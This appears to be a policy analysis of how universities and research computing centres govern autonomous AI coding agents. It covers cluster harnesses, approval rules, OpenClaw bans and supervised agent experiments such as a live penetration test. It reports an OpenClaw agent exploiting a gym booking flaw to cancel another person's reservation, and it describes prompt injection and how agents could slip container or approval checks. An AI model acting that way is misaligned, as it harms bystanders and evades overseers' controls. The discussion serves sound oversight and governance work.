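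Supervised coding assistants raise a different problem, because a user can let one run independently and the cluster's staff would have trouble noticing. For example, a postdoctoral researcher asks an assistant why an analysis keeps running out of memory. The assistant reads the error message, edits the script and proposes a short test. The researcher reads the command and approves it, which Arizona allows. After the tenth test, the researcher gets tired of the prompts and tells the assistant to run all future tests without asking. Under the longer document, the assistant is now an agentic system operating independently, although the researcher has only changed one setting.

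It is also unclear how much a single approval can cover. The assistant might write a script that submits 200 jobs and ask for permission to run it. If the script is fixed and the researcher has read it, one approval seems sufficient, as it would be for a colleague's script. But if the script calls the assistant after each job to choose the next, the researcher is approving 199 of the jobs without knowing what they will be.

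The third case is an agent that edits code, runs it, evaluates the result and repeats until it meets a target. Arizona's longer document gives almost the same description as its first example of an autonomous workflow. Karpathy's autoresearch and the Dublin experiment would both count, and the Dublin experiment shows the kind of work such a ban would prevent. Over about ten weeks, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent submitted about 150 jobs and used around 2,400 hours of GPU time. It worked on one experiment at a time, wrote down its reason for each change before submitting the job, and reversed the changes that did not help. The researchers spent one or two hours a day watching for problems during active phases, but they did not approve each step.

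Apart from the two attempts to train on the login node, Safdar and Saadeldin report no harm to the cluster. The agent also sometimes mistook a queued job for a running one and tried to interpret results that didn't exist, so the researchers simplified the scheduler's replies to "queued", "running" or "finished". This is only one case, and researchers who had damaged other people's files might have been slower to publish.

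Read literally, Arizona's definition requires an objective, condition or threshold that ends the run, so it might exclude an agent with no stopping rule. In the Dublin experiment, for example, the researchers set no final target and stopped when progress seemed to have stalled. The listed examples make clear that Arizona didn't intend this exclusion, but the definition would work better without the endpoint requirement.

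Even with that correction, the definition depends on who approves an agent's actions, not on what the agent can reach. An agent confined to one compute node, with no network and only a copy of the data, is classified the same way as one that can change a whole department's files. By contrast, a safety officer can put an enclosed laser in a lower class. Arizona's approach is easier to apply because staff don't have to judge how well an agent is confined.

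### How Southern California checks an agent's actions

USC's Center for Advanced Research Computing (CARC) lets researchers use two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on its clusters. According to CARC's *AI Coding Agents* (2026), thousands of people share these clusters and their file systems. CARC has therefore installed what it calls a harness, a set of rules and checks that take effect whenever someone starts either agent.

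The first layer is a file that the model reads at the start of every session. It explains where to store data, how the login and compute nodes differ, how to submit jobs and which folders to avoid. This can prevent mistakes by an agent that is new to the cluster. USC CARC describes the file as guidance rather than a hard stop, and Arizona likewise refuses to rely on instructions.

The second layer is a fixed list of actions that the agent may take, must ask about or may not take. The agent may not, for example, read the user's private login keys or change system files. Users can't loosen these rules in the supported version of the agent, because only the cluster's administrators can edit the file that contains them. CARC has also turned off the mode that lets an agent skip its approval prompts.

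A fixed list can't cover actions that are safe in one place and dangerous in another, so the third layer is a small program that checks each command or file operation before the agent runs it. The program allows the action, blocks it or prompts the user, and records the decision in an audit log.

Suppose a student's agent tries to clear space by deleting old results in another group's project folder. The file permissions might allow it because someone once gave the student access for a joint project, but the program checks the folder named in the command and blocks the deletion. The program also blocks large parallel computations on a login node and returns a message directing the agent to request a compute node. The agent can edit ordinary project files without interruption, but it needs the student's approval before submitting a job or sending code to an outside repository. The student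 sees the job script before it is submitted and can check how much computing time it requests.

To test the third layer, CARC staff first fed the program hundreds of simulated calls and checked that it gave the expected answer to each, without executing any of the commands. Then, during a maintenance period, they put the agents through more than sixty real scenarios on the cluster and adjusted the rules. This is more testing than most of the other clusters report. However, CARC does not say how many commands the program wrongly allowed or blocked, and simulated calls can only test for mistakes that the staff have thought of. The audit log could help them find others.

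CARC acknowledges that its settings apply only to the supported agents, and that a firm boundary across the cluster would also require network and credential controls.

If a USC student leaves an agent running in a loop overnight, it will pause before submitting its first job and wait for approval. It could do more if it were already running inside a job on a compute node, where the rule against heavy work on login nodes doesn't apply. But an agent that needs a new job for every experiment, as in Dublin, can't run unattended under these rules. Arizona and USC both want a person to approve each submission. USC uses software to request approval, while Arizona relies on users to follow the rule and on staff to notice when they don't.

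### Purdue, LUMI and Fred Hutch

Purdue University's research computing centre once tried something similar to USC's fixed rules. According to Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)*, the centre published permission settings for five coding agents and described them as enforced on its clusters. It withdrew them after testing because it found that a system-wide settings file "does not reliably control" agents that users install and configure themselves. The centre now gives agents information about each cluster and leaves the permissions to users.

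Purdue's experience weakens the case for USC's second layer but doesn't eliminate it. Many accidents involve people who never meant to get around the rules, and a safe default will help them even if a determined user could avoid it. But a centre shouldn't tell researchers that software enforces a rule when the software might not be working. A student who believes the cluster will block a dangerous deletion may approve commands less carefully.

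Purdue still relies mainly on the scheduler to limit agents. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* requires agents to run any substantial computation as a scheduled job with an explicit time limit. If an agent loses track of a job it started, the scheduler will eventually end it, whichever agent the researcher has installed. But the limit applies to each job, and an agent can submit another when the first one ends. In the Dublin experiment, the agent worked for ten weeks, but its median training run took about two and a half hours, which would fit within most time limits.

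Purdue RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations* distinguishes research tasks from operations. Users can let an agent iterate when it is writing or debugging analysis code, because mistakes there usually do little harm and show up quickly. Deleting data, cancelling jobs and changing permissions count as operations, where an error can do much more harm. The distinction is useful, but a single run can include both. For example, an agent debugging an analysis may delete old results to make room for new ones.

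Purdue RCAC's *Agentic AI at RCAC* calls the centre's position "proactive engagement, not prohibition". In *Hello Computer*, Lentner (2026), a scientist at the centre, supports this position by arguing that agents speed up familiar mistakes without making them larger. People have always been able to delete a project folder or waste a group's computing allocation, and clusters already limit the damage with quotas, caps on the number of jobs and restrictions on administrator access. On this view, a centre should strengthen those protections before inventing new ones.

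That argument is persuasive for computing time, since a group can't use more than its quota however quickly an agent works. It is less persuasive for harms that quotas don't limit, such as an agent deleting the group's own data. Speed can also make such a loss larger. If a person deletes the wrong folders one at a time, someone may notice after the third, but an agent could delete them all before anyone looks.

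LUMI mostly relies on making users responsible for their agents. Its general terms of use already held people responsible for the use of their accounts (LUMI, 2026), and the published version of its *AI agent guide* applies this to everything an agent does. The guide also advises users to monitor their agent, avoid running more than one, and put it in a container, an isolated environment that restricts which files it can reach. It was adapted from Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC*, which also warns that administrators may stop agents without notice if a login node becomes unstable.

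LUMI has a stricter rule that forbids users from giving their login credentials to an agent that runs on somebody else's system, such as an online chatbot, because the terms of use prohibit sharing access. Users may run an agent on their own workstation and let it connect to the supercomputer. This distinction is clear and doesn't depend on how autonomous the agent is. It also means that somebody with an account controls the machine where the agent runs and can switch the agent off.

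Responsibility gives users a reason to be careful, but LUMI does not back up its supercomputer file systems, so a doctoral student whose agent deletes a colleague's data may be fully responsible and still unable to restore it. LUMI has released a ready-made container for coding agents, so users don't have to build one. According to its guide, LUMI may introduce stricter rules if the system becomes unstable.

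Fred Hutch's main concern is confidential data. It prohibits any AI tool on the cluster that sends prompts, data or usage information to outside servers, unless the centre has formally approved an exception. This excludes most commercial coding agents because, according to USC's guidance, they run commands on the cluster but send file contents, error messages and command output to a model in the provider's cloud. Researchers may still use models that run entirely on Fred Hutch's own machines without outbound connections.

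Fred Hutch also says that AI tools should write workflow scripts instead of submitting or managing jobs directly. A person can then review the whole script before it uses shared resources, and other researchers can rerun it. In a first draft of its guidance, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Center for High Throughput Computing similarly recommends using agents to prepare and troubleshoot jobs but not to run the scientific work on the machines where people sign in. In another version, the center suggests giving the agent a file of instructions but warns that this does not replace reviewing what the agent does.

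| Cluster | Can an agent work unattended? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | No | A person approves the agent's actions; staff can end the run |
| USC CARC | Only until it reaches an action that needs approval | Fixed permissions and a check before each action |
| Purdue RCAC | Users may let it iterate on research code | Scheduled jobs with time limits; users set their own permissions |
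| LUMI | The guide advises against relying on it | The user's responsibility and monitoring, preferably with a container |
| Fred Hutch | Not with an outside model, and it should not submit jobs | No connections to outside AI services; a person reviews workflows |

### Prohibition or supervised permission

The best argument for Arizona's ban is that a cluster's staff can't inspect every agent. A careful researcher's agent in a well-built container may look the same to them as a careless researcher's agent with full access, since both edit files and submit jobs. A simple rule lets staff act on what they see. If they stop a harmless agent, one researcher loses some work, but if they hesitate while an agent deletes shared data, several groups may lose work that nobody can recover. The ban also applies only to the shared cluster, so researchers can still use an isolated workstation, where a mistake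 affects fewer people.

Zheng and colleagues consider bans hard to enforce because agents use the same accounts and commands as people. The team had to infer which was which from the program that had started each process. This method can identify well-known products, but it could miss an agent that a research group has built itself. Zheng and colleagues also argue that bans would sacrifice the benefits of agents. A ban might encourage researchers to hide their use of agents, in which case staff would learn about problems later than they do now.

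Another problem with requiring approval for every action is that a user could comply with Arizona's rule without reading the commands they approve. An agent working steadily at Harvard's median rate would issue almost 1,700 commands in an eight-hour day (3.53 × 60 × 8), and hardly anyone could read them all carefully. The US Department of Energy's supercomputing centre NERSC, which many university researchers use, warns of "approval fatigue", when people confirm so many routine actions that the prompts lose their meaning.

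The case for supervised permission is strongest here. Software can check every command equally thoroughly at any hour and send only the few that matter to the user for approval. A student who sees only five requests in an hour is more likely to notice that one of them would submit 200 jobs. The checks also leave a record that staff can use to reconstruct accidents and as evidence for changing the rules. Allowing researchers to use agents openly also gives them less reason to hide that use.

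But supervision still requires someone to be there to approve the agent's requests. To run an agent without approval prompts, NERSC advises users to put it in a container with no network access and make any outside data read-only. It also says that programs started by the agent should inherit these restrictions, since the agent could otherwise use them to bypass the container's limits. If something goes wrong, the agent can still ruin its own working files and waste its computing allocation, but it should not be able to change anyone else's data.

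NERSC's arrangement suits experiments like the one in Dublin better than Arizona's or USC's. However, someone has to build the container properly, and a cluster that allowed this arrangement would need to check the container. Any connection to a commercial model would need the same care as in a closed testbed.

A centre could also put the checks in a service between the agent and the cluster. *Diamond Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent can send work to several supercomputers without staying on their login nodes. The system uses fixed rules to check each request against the user's authorisation, computing budget, time limit and site policies. A centre could apply such rules to any agent a researcher chose, avoiding the difficulty Purdue found with settings files. It would still have to prevent agents from reaching the scheduler by another route.

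Arizona's ban is a defensible starting point for a cluster with a small staff and no tested containers. If a university can provide and check an isolated environment, banning an agent from it just because nobody approves each command is harder to justify.

### People outside the cluster

Arizona's grounds for stopping an agent concern the system, its data and its users. Some of the same rules also protect people outside the university, but mostly as a side effect. For example, the ban on unattended control includes network activity, so it would cover an agent that tried passwords on another institution's server overnight. At USC, an agent has to ask before it sends code to an outside repository, but CARC describes no similar check on its requests to other people's websites.

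Suppose a student at USC wants photographs from a small museum's online catalogue. An agent writes a program to download them, and the student approves the job after checking that it requests only one processor and two hours. The program loads hundreds of pages a second, and the museum's website stops working. The job stays within its memory and time limits, deletes nothing and puts little load on the scheduler, so the cluster's staff might not know about the problem until the museum complains.

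The same could happen under most of the other policies. LUMI and Purdue would hold the student responsible afterwards. NERSC forbids agents to do security testing, which would protect outsiders from one kind of harm if the user and agent obeyed, but the student was only downloading pictures. Blocking all outside connections would prevent the accident but also interfere with ordinary work. At Harvard, 77.2% of agent users had fetched something from outside through the login nodes, often code or software packages.

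Fred Hutch's rules may protect outsiders better than the others do, even though the centre wrote them to keep data in. An agent that runs without outbound connections can't overload a museum's website or break into another university's systems. But the rules cover only the cluster. If a researcher moves the same agent to a laptop or a personal cloud account, it no longer endangers the cluster's other users, but it could still overload the museum's website.

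## Bans on agent software and the reach of information security policy

Cluster rules stop applying when a researcher moves an agent to a laptop, but information security rules may still cover it because they apply to university devices, campus networks and university accounts. In 2026 several universities used these rules to ban or discourage an agent called OpenClaw. Such a ban may cover an experiment on one computer but not the same experiment on another, regardless of how much damage the agent could do.

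### An agent with its owner's access

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, relies on a language model such as Claude or DeepSeek, and takes instructions through messaging apps. It can read and change files, run commands and send email while the user is away. Within four months, more than 250,000 people had bookmarked it on the software site GitHub, according to the Imperial College London blog post *What Does an OpenClaw Strategy Look Like for Higher Education?* (Cowell, 2026).

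Security was not a priority for OpenClaw at first. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* explains that the program stored access keys unencrypted, so any other program on the computer could read them. OpenClaw is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. An attacker could steal the keys this way. Ben Seri of the company Zafran Security told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw's only rule "is that it has no rules", which was also why people liked it. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, includes a sandbox but leaves it off by default.

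An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenClaw agent that found an Australian gym's booking system let anyone cancel other people's reservations. The agent tried this on the person at the top of the waiting list, then told its user that they had moved from fourth place to third.

The University of Toronto responded with a warning instead of a ban. Its *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), published on 4 February, reported a flaw that security researchers had found in the program. The notification advised users to turn off automatic downloads and review each package before applying it. This advice also applied to other software that updates through NPM, a source of open-source code packages that attackers had recently tampered with.

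### Helsinki, Hong Kong and Colorado

The University of Helsinki prohibited OpenClaw on its centrally managed devices from 7 May 2026. In a notice dated 28 May, the University of Helsinki (2026) cited ethics, information security, data protection and risk management. Its main concern was the program's extensive access to computers that may hold personal data or non-public university information, which the university considered an unacceptable risk. The ban was a precaution, as staff had already found OpenClaw on managed devices but nobody had reported any damage.

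The ban also covers similar "personal autonomous agent platforms", because an open-source project can reappear under a new name. Helsinki gives IronClaw, ZeroClaw and Nanobot as examples. Including similar platforms is sensible, since OpenClaw had already had several names by the end of January. But the notice does not define "personal", so it is unclear whether the ban covers a coding agent that a researcher runs from a command line.

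People who want to use OpenClaw for AI research can apply to Sasu Tarkoma, the dean of the Faculty of Science, for permission. The agent must run in an isolated environment, have its own accounts with limited rights, and process only open or synthetic data. Permission is only for AI research, so a historian who wants an agent to sort scanned letters apparently can't apply.

On 27 March, after a warning from Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2026) reminded users not to install OpenClaw or its variants on machines connected to the campus network. The rule therefore covers a student's own laptop on the campus wifi, but apparently not a university laptop used only at home. CUHK also forbids users to process personal data with such tools, and its notice contains no exception for research.

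A university's software ban can apply to its networks as well as its devices. The University at Buffalo banned the Chinese AI service DeepSeek over concerns about foreign surveillance. According to Zamer (2026), in *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban*, staff and students may not use DeepSeek on university-owned devices or on any device connected to the university's networks.

Colorado State University's position is less clear. Its *Cybersecurity* page advises students and staff not to use OpenClaw on university devices or accounts. Claw Times, a news site that covers AI agents, described the university's full notice as a ban on all university-owned and university-managed devices and reported that researchers who consider OpenClaw essential can request an exception. The university's summary does not mention exceptions, so the details depend on Claw Times' report.

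Southern Methodist University's wording is also ambiguous. In April, its chief information security officer described OpenClaw in the *OIT Quarterly Security Update* as "not approved" for university-owned or managed devices (Taylor, 2026). This could mean that using it violates policy or only that the university advises against it, and the difference matters if someone uses it anyway.

### How an account agreement supports a ban

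Colorado State already had most of the powers it needed to deal with OpenClaw. Under the Colorado State University System's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in force since October 2020, anyone given access to the university's devices, networks and data accepts responsibility for their own misuse, and for misuse by others that they knowingly permit or enable, for example by sharing a password. The policy also prohibits anything that interferes with the normal operation of computers or networks, "intentionally or otherwise", so a researcher whose agent floods the network has broken the rules even if the researcher didn't intend it.

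Colorado State University's *Policies & Standards* requires a security review only for IT purchases above a certain price, so the review would not cover a free program that someone downloads, such as OpenClaw. Minnesota's vendor review would not cover downloaded programs either. A notice about a particular program helps close this gap.

Staff then have to find out who is using the program. Helsinki's experience shows that a university can detect OpenClaw on computers it manages. An agent that runs elsewhere and uses a university system through its owner's browser is much harder to detect, because its activity looks like the owner's. The *Agentic AI Guidelines* from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, acknowledge that agents are probably using the school's systems already, with "no reliable means of detection". Wharton recommends logging both the agent's requests and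 the systems' responses. If a system receives a request that doesn't match any approved agent's log, staff can investigate.

If Colorado State's staff find a serious problem, they may examine the relevant files and immediately restrict the user's access. Claw Times reports that the university told people who had already installed OpenClaw to revoke its permissions for Microsoft 365, Canvas and OneDrive, uninstall it, and check their sent email, cloud files and calendars for anything they had not done themselves. Revoking the permissions is important because uninstalling the program does not necessarily cancel its access.

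### Who answers for what the agent does

Acceptable use policies usually predate agents, so it is unclear whether an agent counts as the user's tool or as somebody else using the account. If it is a tool, its actions are the user's own, but if it resembles another person, the user may have broken a rule just by giving it access. Colorado State's policy prohibits allowing "another" to use one's services, even temporarily, and NYU forbids causing or allowing access by "anyone" it has not permitted, though both rules were presumably written with people in mind.

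The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools*, a help article from May 2026, tells faculty and staff to be as cautious with a tool that can take actions as they would be about giving another person access, which it says violates the acceptable use policy. They may use agentic features only with the institution's explicit approval. Taken literally, this requires approval even for a harmless agent that files a researcher's own notes in a university account.

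Which reading applies could affect a researcher whose agent does something unexpected. Under Colorado State's policy, a user is responsible for other people's misuse only if they knowingly permitted or enabled it. A student could argue that they knowingly gave the agent access to their email but did not know it would send 500 messages. That argument is weaker if the agent is treated as the student's software.

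Wharton avoids this problem by assuming that users are accountable for anything an agent does on their behalf. It bases this assumption partly on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts. The passage it quotes protects contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind. This helps when an agent buys a plane ticket, but does not establish who is at fault when an agent deletes a colleague's files. A university can still hold users responsible for such damage through its own rules.

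Accountability also requires users to know what they are agreeing to. Under Wharton's guidance, an agent must state what it will do and get the user's consent. It may not have more access than the user, and its access should expire or be easy to revoke. Wharton considers oversight insufficient if the agent decides which of its own actions need consent, unless someone has explicitly accepted the risk. Wharton acknowledges that a typical user, even with training, can't be expected to work out which controls are adequate across several systems. It recommends that the school provide approved set-ups, which seems fairer than blaming users who guess wrong.

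Wharton proposes letting agents use Penn's systems only through connections designed for agents. An agent could not take over a session its owner had opened with a PennKey, the university's standard login. Anyone caught allowing this would at least lose access to the affected system until the problem was resolved. Wharton would prefer the whole university to adopt the rule, because every school uses PennKey.

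The guidance does not cover Penn users' access to systems outside the university, contained local use that does not involve multiple systems, or how useful agents are. The first two exclusions matter most for research. A student who tests an agent on one isolated workstation gets no guidance on whether the isolation is good enough. A student whose agent visits thousands of other organisations' websites gets no guidance either, although that experiment could harm people with no connection to the university. These exclusions are understandable in a document about protecting Penn's systems, but they would be serious omissions from rules for agent experiments.

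### Is a research exception a form of prior approval?

Helsinki's permission is a form of prior approval, because a named person, the dean, must agree before the research begins. Unlike the safety inspectors at Texas Tech in 2010, the dean belongs to the academic hierarchy and may find it easier to refuse a professor.

At Colorado State, researchers reportedly have to document four things:

- the purpose of the research
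- the sensitivity of the data
- the safeguards they propose
- how long they intend to use OpenClaw

They submit the request through the IT help desk portal, but Claw Times does not report who decides. Fordham University similarly requires a request for exceptions to its information security rules, and its *Unauthorized Network Device Restriction Policy* (2026) requires enough notice for staff to analyse and document the risk, review the request and inform other university officials where necessary.

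Wuhan University of Science and Technology may have the most detailed conditions. According to AcademicJobs' *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent*, researchers there must get approval, use a sandbox, minimal permissions and only approved plug-ins, log everything, and follow procedures for reporting emergencies. AcademicJobs is a recruitment site, so its summary is weaker evidence than the university's notice would be. If the summary is accurate, these conditions are close to an experimental protocol.

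However, all these exceptions mainly permit the use of a piece of software. Suppose Colorado State lets a student run OpenClaw on an isolated machine for three months to summarise public web pages. In the second month, the student asks it to check whether the same websites have weak passwords. The software, machine, dates and websites are the same, but the purpose has changed, and Claw Times does not report whether that requires a new request. If the student had written their own agent to do the same work, the OpenClaw notice might not have applied, although the acceptable use policy forbids using university resources to break into other systems.

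An exception to a software ban could also serve as approval of the experiment if the form asked which outside systems the agent might contact and who could stop it. The researcher would have to reapply when either answer changed. DETERLab already asked users for outside addresses. But the reviewer would need to understand the experiment as well as the university's data rules, and an IT help desk may not have anyone who understands both.

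### One experiment on four computers

Suppose a doctoral student wants to measure how often OpenClaw obeys hidden instructions in web pages. The student writes the pages and uses no personal data. Permission to run the experiment depends on which computer the student uses.

| Where OpenClaw runs | Helsinki | CUHK | Colorado State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed university laptop | Prohibited without permission | Prohibited if it connects to the campus network | Advised against, with a reported research exception |
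| Laboratory-owned server | Prohibited only if centrally managed | Prohibited if it connects to the campus network | Same as the laptop |
| Cloud account paid from a grant | Apparently not covered | Not covered unless it connects to the campus network | Unclear, unless the agent uses a university account |
| Student's own computer, off campus | Not covered | Not covered unless it connects to the campus network | Covered if the agent uses a university account |

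The university has the most control over managed laptops. University staff choose the security software and can see what the student has installed. Wharton suggests that such security software could also block known agents from running.

The laboratory server is harder to classify because the university owns it, but a postdoctoral researcher may be the only person who maintains it. In that case, Helsinki's ban, which covers "centrally managed" devices, probably doesn't apply. A rule for devices that the university owns or manages would remove the doubt. *Endpoint System Baseline* (Lin, 2026) uses this wording in security requirements for California State University, Fullerton. Some general rules would cover the experiment without mentioning agents. The Bren School, part of the University of California, allows only approved and licensed software on certain university-owned computers that lack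 multi-factor authentication for administrators, including researchers' servers.

Even if a rule covers the server, the university may not be monitoring it. In 2025 the University of Colorado Boulder told faculty and staff to install software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Moore and Stanek (2025), the provost and the vice chancellor for information technology, called compliance a "baseline expectation" but promised separate information about "non-standard cases". A server that controls an old microscope might well be such a case. Its owners could have a good technical reason not to install the software, but the security office would then know less about what an agent was doing there.

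Whether an acceptable use policy covers the cloud account depends largely on who signed the contract. Colorado State's policy covers technology that the university provides or contracts for, including cloud storage. If the PI opened the account personally and charged it to the grant, the policy less clearly applies. Signing up with a university email address doesn't settle whether the account is covered. Syracuse University's *Not All AI Tools Are Created Equal* warns that a personal account on an AI tool is not an approved university service, whichever address the person used.

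A review of the cloud provider would also miss much of the risk. Coppin State University's *Cloud Oversight and Governance Policy* requires annual reviews of cloud providers' security, and the vice president for information technology or a designee must approve exceptions. Such a review could show that a provider protects its data centres well, but not that a student has given an agent the key to the group's whole account. If something goes wrong, the university can block the student's login and any connection to campus, but it may not be able to shut down the rented machine.

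Information security staff have the least control over a student's own computer at home, but they can still protect university data by controlling access to it. California State University, Bakersfield generally allows access to systems with sensitive data only from state-owned devices. Seattle Pacific University's *Use of Personal / Un-Managed Devices for Work* warns that the university may need to inspect a personal computer or cloud account that holds university data connected with an incident. Neither rule helps if the student uses a private account and pages they wrote themselves. The security office then has no device it can inspect or connection it can cut, even if the experiment is part of a university thesis.

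That may be harmless for this experiment. If the student instead asked the agent to look for flaws in strangers' websites, the home computer would be the worst place to run it, because nobody at the university would see the traffic. The student would have the same technical knowledge and PI as in the laboratory, but much less supervision.

### What bans achieve and what they may cost

The best argument for a ban is that a university can issue one quickly. OpenClaw became popular in late January 2026, and CUHK had issued its notice by the end of March. The University of Guelph's broader *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026), from Canada, lists permitted and unauthorised uses, links them to the sensitivity of the data, and has separate guidance on agents and research. It will probably be more useful to researchers than a ban, but the university did not approve it until 23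 June. In the meantime, anyone could have installed a program with known security flaws on a computer containing student records.

A ban on a named program is also easy to apply, because IT staff can search managed computers for OpenClaw without judging whether each user has configured it safely. Most people who install it to organise their email have no research reason to take the risk, so the university loses little by stopping them. But none of the universities discussed here has published figures showing that its ban reduced installations or prevented an incident. Helsinki had no reported damage before its ban, so having none afterwards would not show that the ban worked.

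Cowell argues that bans push people towards versions that are harder to monitor. His evidence is that Chinese developers released their own versions in the same week that government agencies restricted OpenClaw. On 11 March, Reuters reported that agencies and state-owned companies had warned staff against installing it on office devices, while technology companies and some local governments were promoting it. The developers may have been responding more to that enthusiasm than to the restrictions. Their releases are also weak evidence of how a university researcher responds to a notice from the IT department.

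Evidence from companies shows that people install agents without asking. The security firm Token Security found OpenClaw or a variant on employees' devices at up to 22% of the customers it monitored, according to American Banker's *OpenClaw AI creates shadow IT risks for banks*. This is the share of companies with at least some use, not the share of employees using it. The figure dates from February, before the university bans discussed here, so it can't show whether the bans moved anyone to an unmonitored machine. That effect is plausible, especially when people have a personal laptop on the same desk, but nobody seems to have measured it at a university.

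In principle, these bans can hinder research. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes computer scientists at Northeastern University running OpenClaw agents that keep their own files and memories and install tools as they need them. A ban like CUHK's would stop a similar group from doing this on the campus network. There is no documented case of a university ban ending a research project, but if a student changed topics because of a ban, it would probably go unrecorded.

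Universities can reduce both problems by giving researchers somewhere safe to work. Cowell recommends approved environments with clear limits on data, and Wharton makes a similar case for supported set-ups. This would be a stronger approach than an exception process alone, since a researcher who must build an isolated environment, write a request and wait for an answer may use a laptop at home instead. Helsinki requires isolation, but its notice does not offer researchers an isolated machine.

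## Two agent experiments by university groups: Stanford and Northeastern

In 2025, a Stanford-led team let AI agents search a live university network for security flaws while researchers and IT staff watched. In early 2026, a group at Northeastern University gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and ran them on rented computers for about two weeks. The Stanford agents had a more dangerous task but much closer supervision. Both groups described their arrangements in enough detail to compare who was watching, who could stop an agent, and roughly how much staff time continuous observation takes.

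### A penetration test on a working campus network

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into computer systems so that their owner can fix the weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared agents with ten security professionals on a university's computer science network. The network had about 8,000 connected machines (hosts) in 12 sections called subnets. Anyone on the internet could reach seven subnets, but the other five were accessible only through the university's virtual private network (VPN). Lin and colleagues do not name the university, but they thank Stanford's IT staff for collaborating closely with them.

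The team built its own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among sub-agents and a separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other used several models as supervisor (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, o3, o3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Each version ran for 16 hours, but the comparison with the professionals used only the first ten.

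The mixed-model version reported 11 flaws, of which nine were valid, and outscored nine of the ten professionals. The GPT-5 version also reported 11, but only six were valid, and it outscored five of the professionals. The researchers devised the scoring system themselves and acknowledge that the sample was too small for statistical tests. They worked with IT staff to fix the confirmed flaws before publication. Since all the models date from 2025, the study is now more useful as an example of supervision than as a measure of what agents can do.

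Lin and colleagues report that no agent went out of scope or did anything unsafe. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only a few runs, and stronger models may behave differently.

### Written limits and people to enforce them

The team defined "out of scope" as any contact with a system outside the listed subnets, including other parts of the university's network and outside companies. "Unsafe" covered actions that could cause an outage, lock people out of their accounts or permanently damage data, as well as attempts to trick people into helping. These definitions were more specific than Texas Tech's phrase "very small amounts", so the people watching had particular actions to look for.

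The university set up the same kind of virtual machine in Google's cloud for the agents and the professionals, with outgoing traffic passing through a VPN. Each participant also received an account with a student's permissions. These permissions could not limit what an agent eventually reached, because its task was to find ways to gain more access. Every professional found at least one flaw that gave administrator-level control of a system, and both versions of ARTEMIS found administrative systems that still accepted default passwords.

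The university also had a vulnerability disclosure policy, with rules for people who look for and report flaws in its systems. The policy prohibited excessively disruptive or destructive actions and included safe-harbour terms, which generally protect people who follow the rules from punishment or legal action. A university can offer this protection only for systems it controls, so the terms would not have covered an agent's activity if it had strayed into a supplier's network.

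The professionals agreed to let the researchers record their screens and commands, and each received $2,000. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research involving people, approved the study. Lin and colleagues discuss this approval in connection with the participants' consent and privacy, and they handled the risk to the network separately with the IT staff. A study that compared agents only with one another might not have needed IRB approval, although the network would have faced the same risk.

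The human professionals had to pause and ask for permission if an action seemed likely to do more harm than good. The agents' instructions told them to stay in scope, avoid disrupting the network and keep their files on the assigned machine, but did not tell them to pause and ask. Two other agents in the comparison, Incalmo and MAPTA, could accept only the list of targets, so the researchers could not give them the rule against disruption. Neither caused any damage, because MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled early.

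Lin and colleagues do not describe a firewall that confined the agents to the permitted subnets. DETER's designers would have considered the written instructions weak evidence that a program would stay within its limits. The arrangement therefore depended heavily on people noticing if an agent ignored the instructions.

### How the live observation worked

Someone from the research team watched the agents' actions throughout the tests, while a member of the IT department monitored the network's logs and infrastructure. The research team's observers were computer science students with experience in networking and security. The university's IT organisation trained them before the study.

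An observer had three independent ways to end a run immediately: killing the agent's process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. Ending a run would not undo changes the agent had made on other computers, but the form for reporting flaws included a request to list anything that needed cleaning up, such as a test account.

Student observers might hesitate to stop their own group's experiment, just as a postdoctoral researcher serving as a lab's laser safety officer might. The IT employee provided a second view from outside the group, based on network records instead of the agent's messages, and could presumably also have cut off the agent's access.

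The IT department also let the agents and professionals do things that the network's defences would normally have blocked. When the defences flagged an action from the test, staff who knew about the experiment decided whether to allow it. Lin and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a real attacker would have faced stronger resistance. A mistaken approval could also have let a harmful action through.

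No agent did anything unsafe, so the experiment did not test whether the observers could stop one in time. ARTEMIS had up to eight sub-agents working at once, and Lin and colleagues do not report how many people monitored them. One person monitoring eight sub-agents could easily notice a dangerous command only after it had run.

The observation also covered only work done through the assigned machines. One professional did considerable preparatory research before receiving a machine, so the recording software could not have captured it. A student who tries an agent on a laptop before a supervised run would leave the same gap in the record.

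### Six agents with email accounts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more open-ended experiment. According to Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*, it began as a "fun weekend experiment". Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks, some giving the agents ordinary tasks and others trying to make them misbehave.

Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, hosted by the cloud company Fly.io. The agents could run any command, and some had administrator rights on their machines. They kept written memories between conversations and could rewrite their own operating instructions. They communicated by email and on the chat service Discord, and some could post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

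Bau Lab (2026), the Northeastern group behind the project, says that nobody had to approve the agents' individual actions. But people started most of the activity by sending a message. The agents could also wake themselves at regular intervals or at set times, but these features often failed. The agents were therefore less independent than ARTEMIS, though they ran for much longer.

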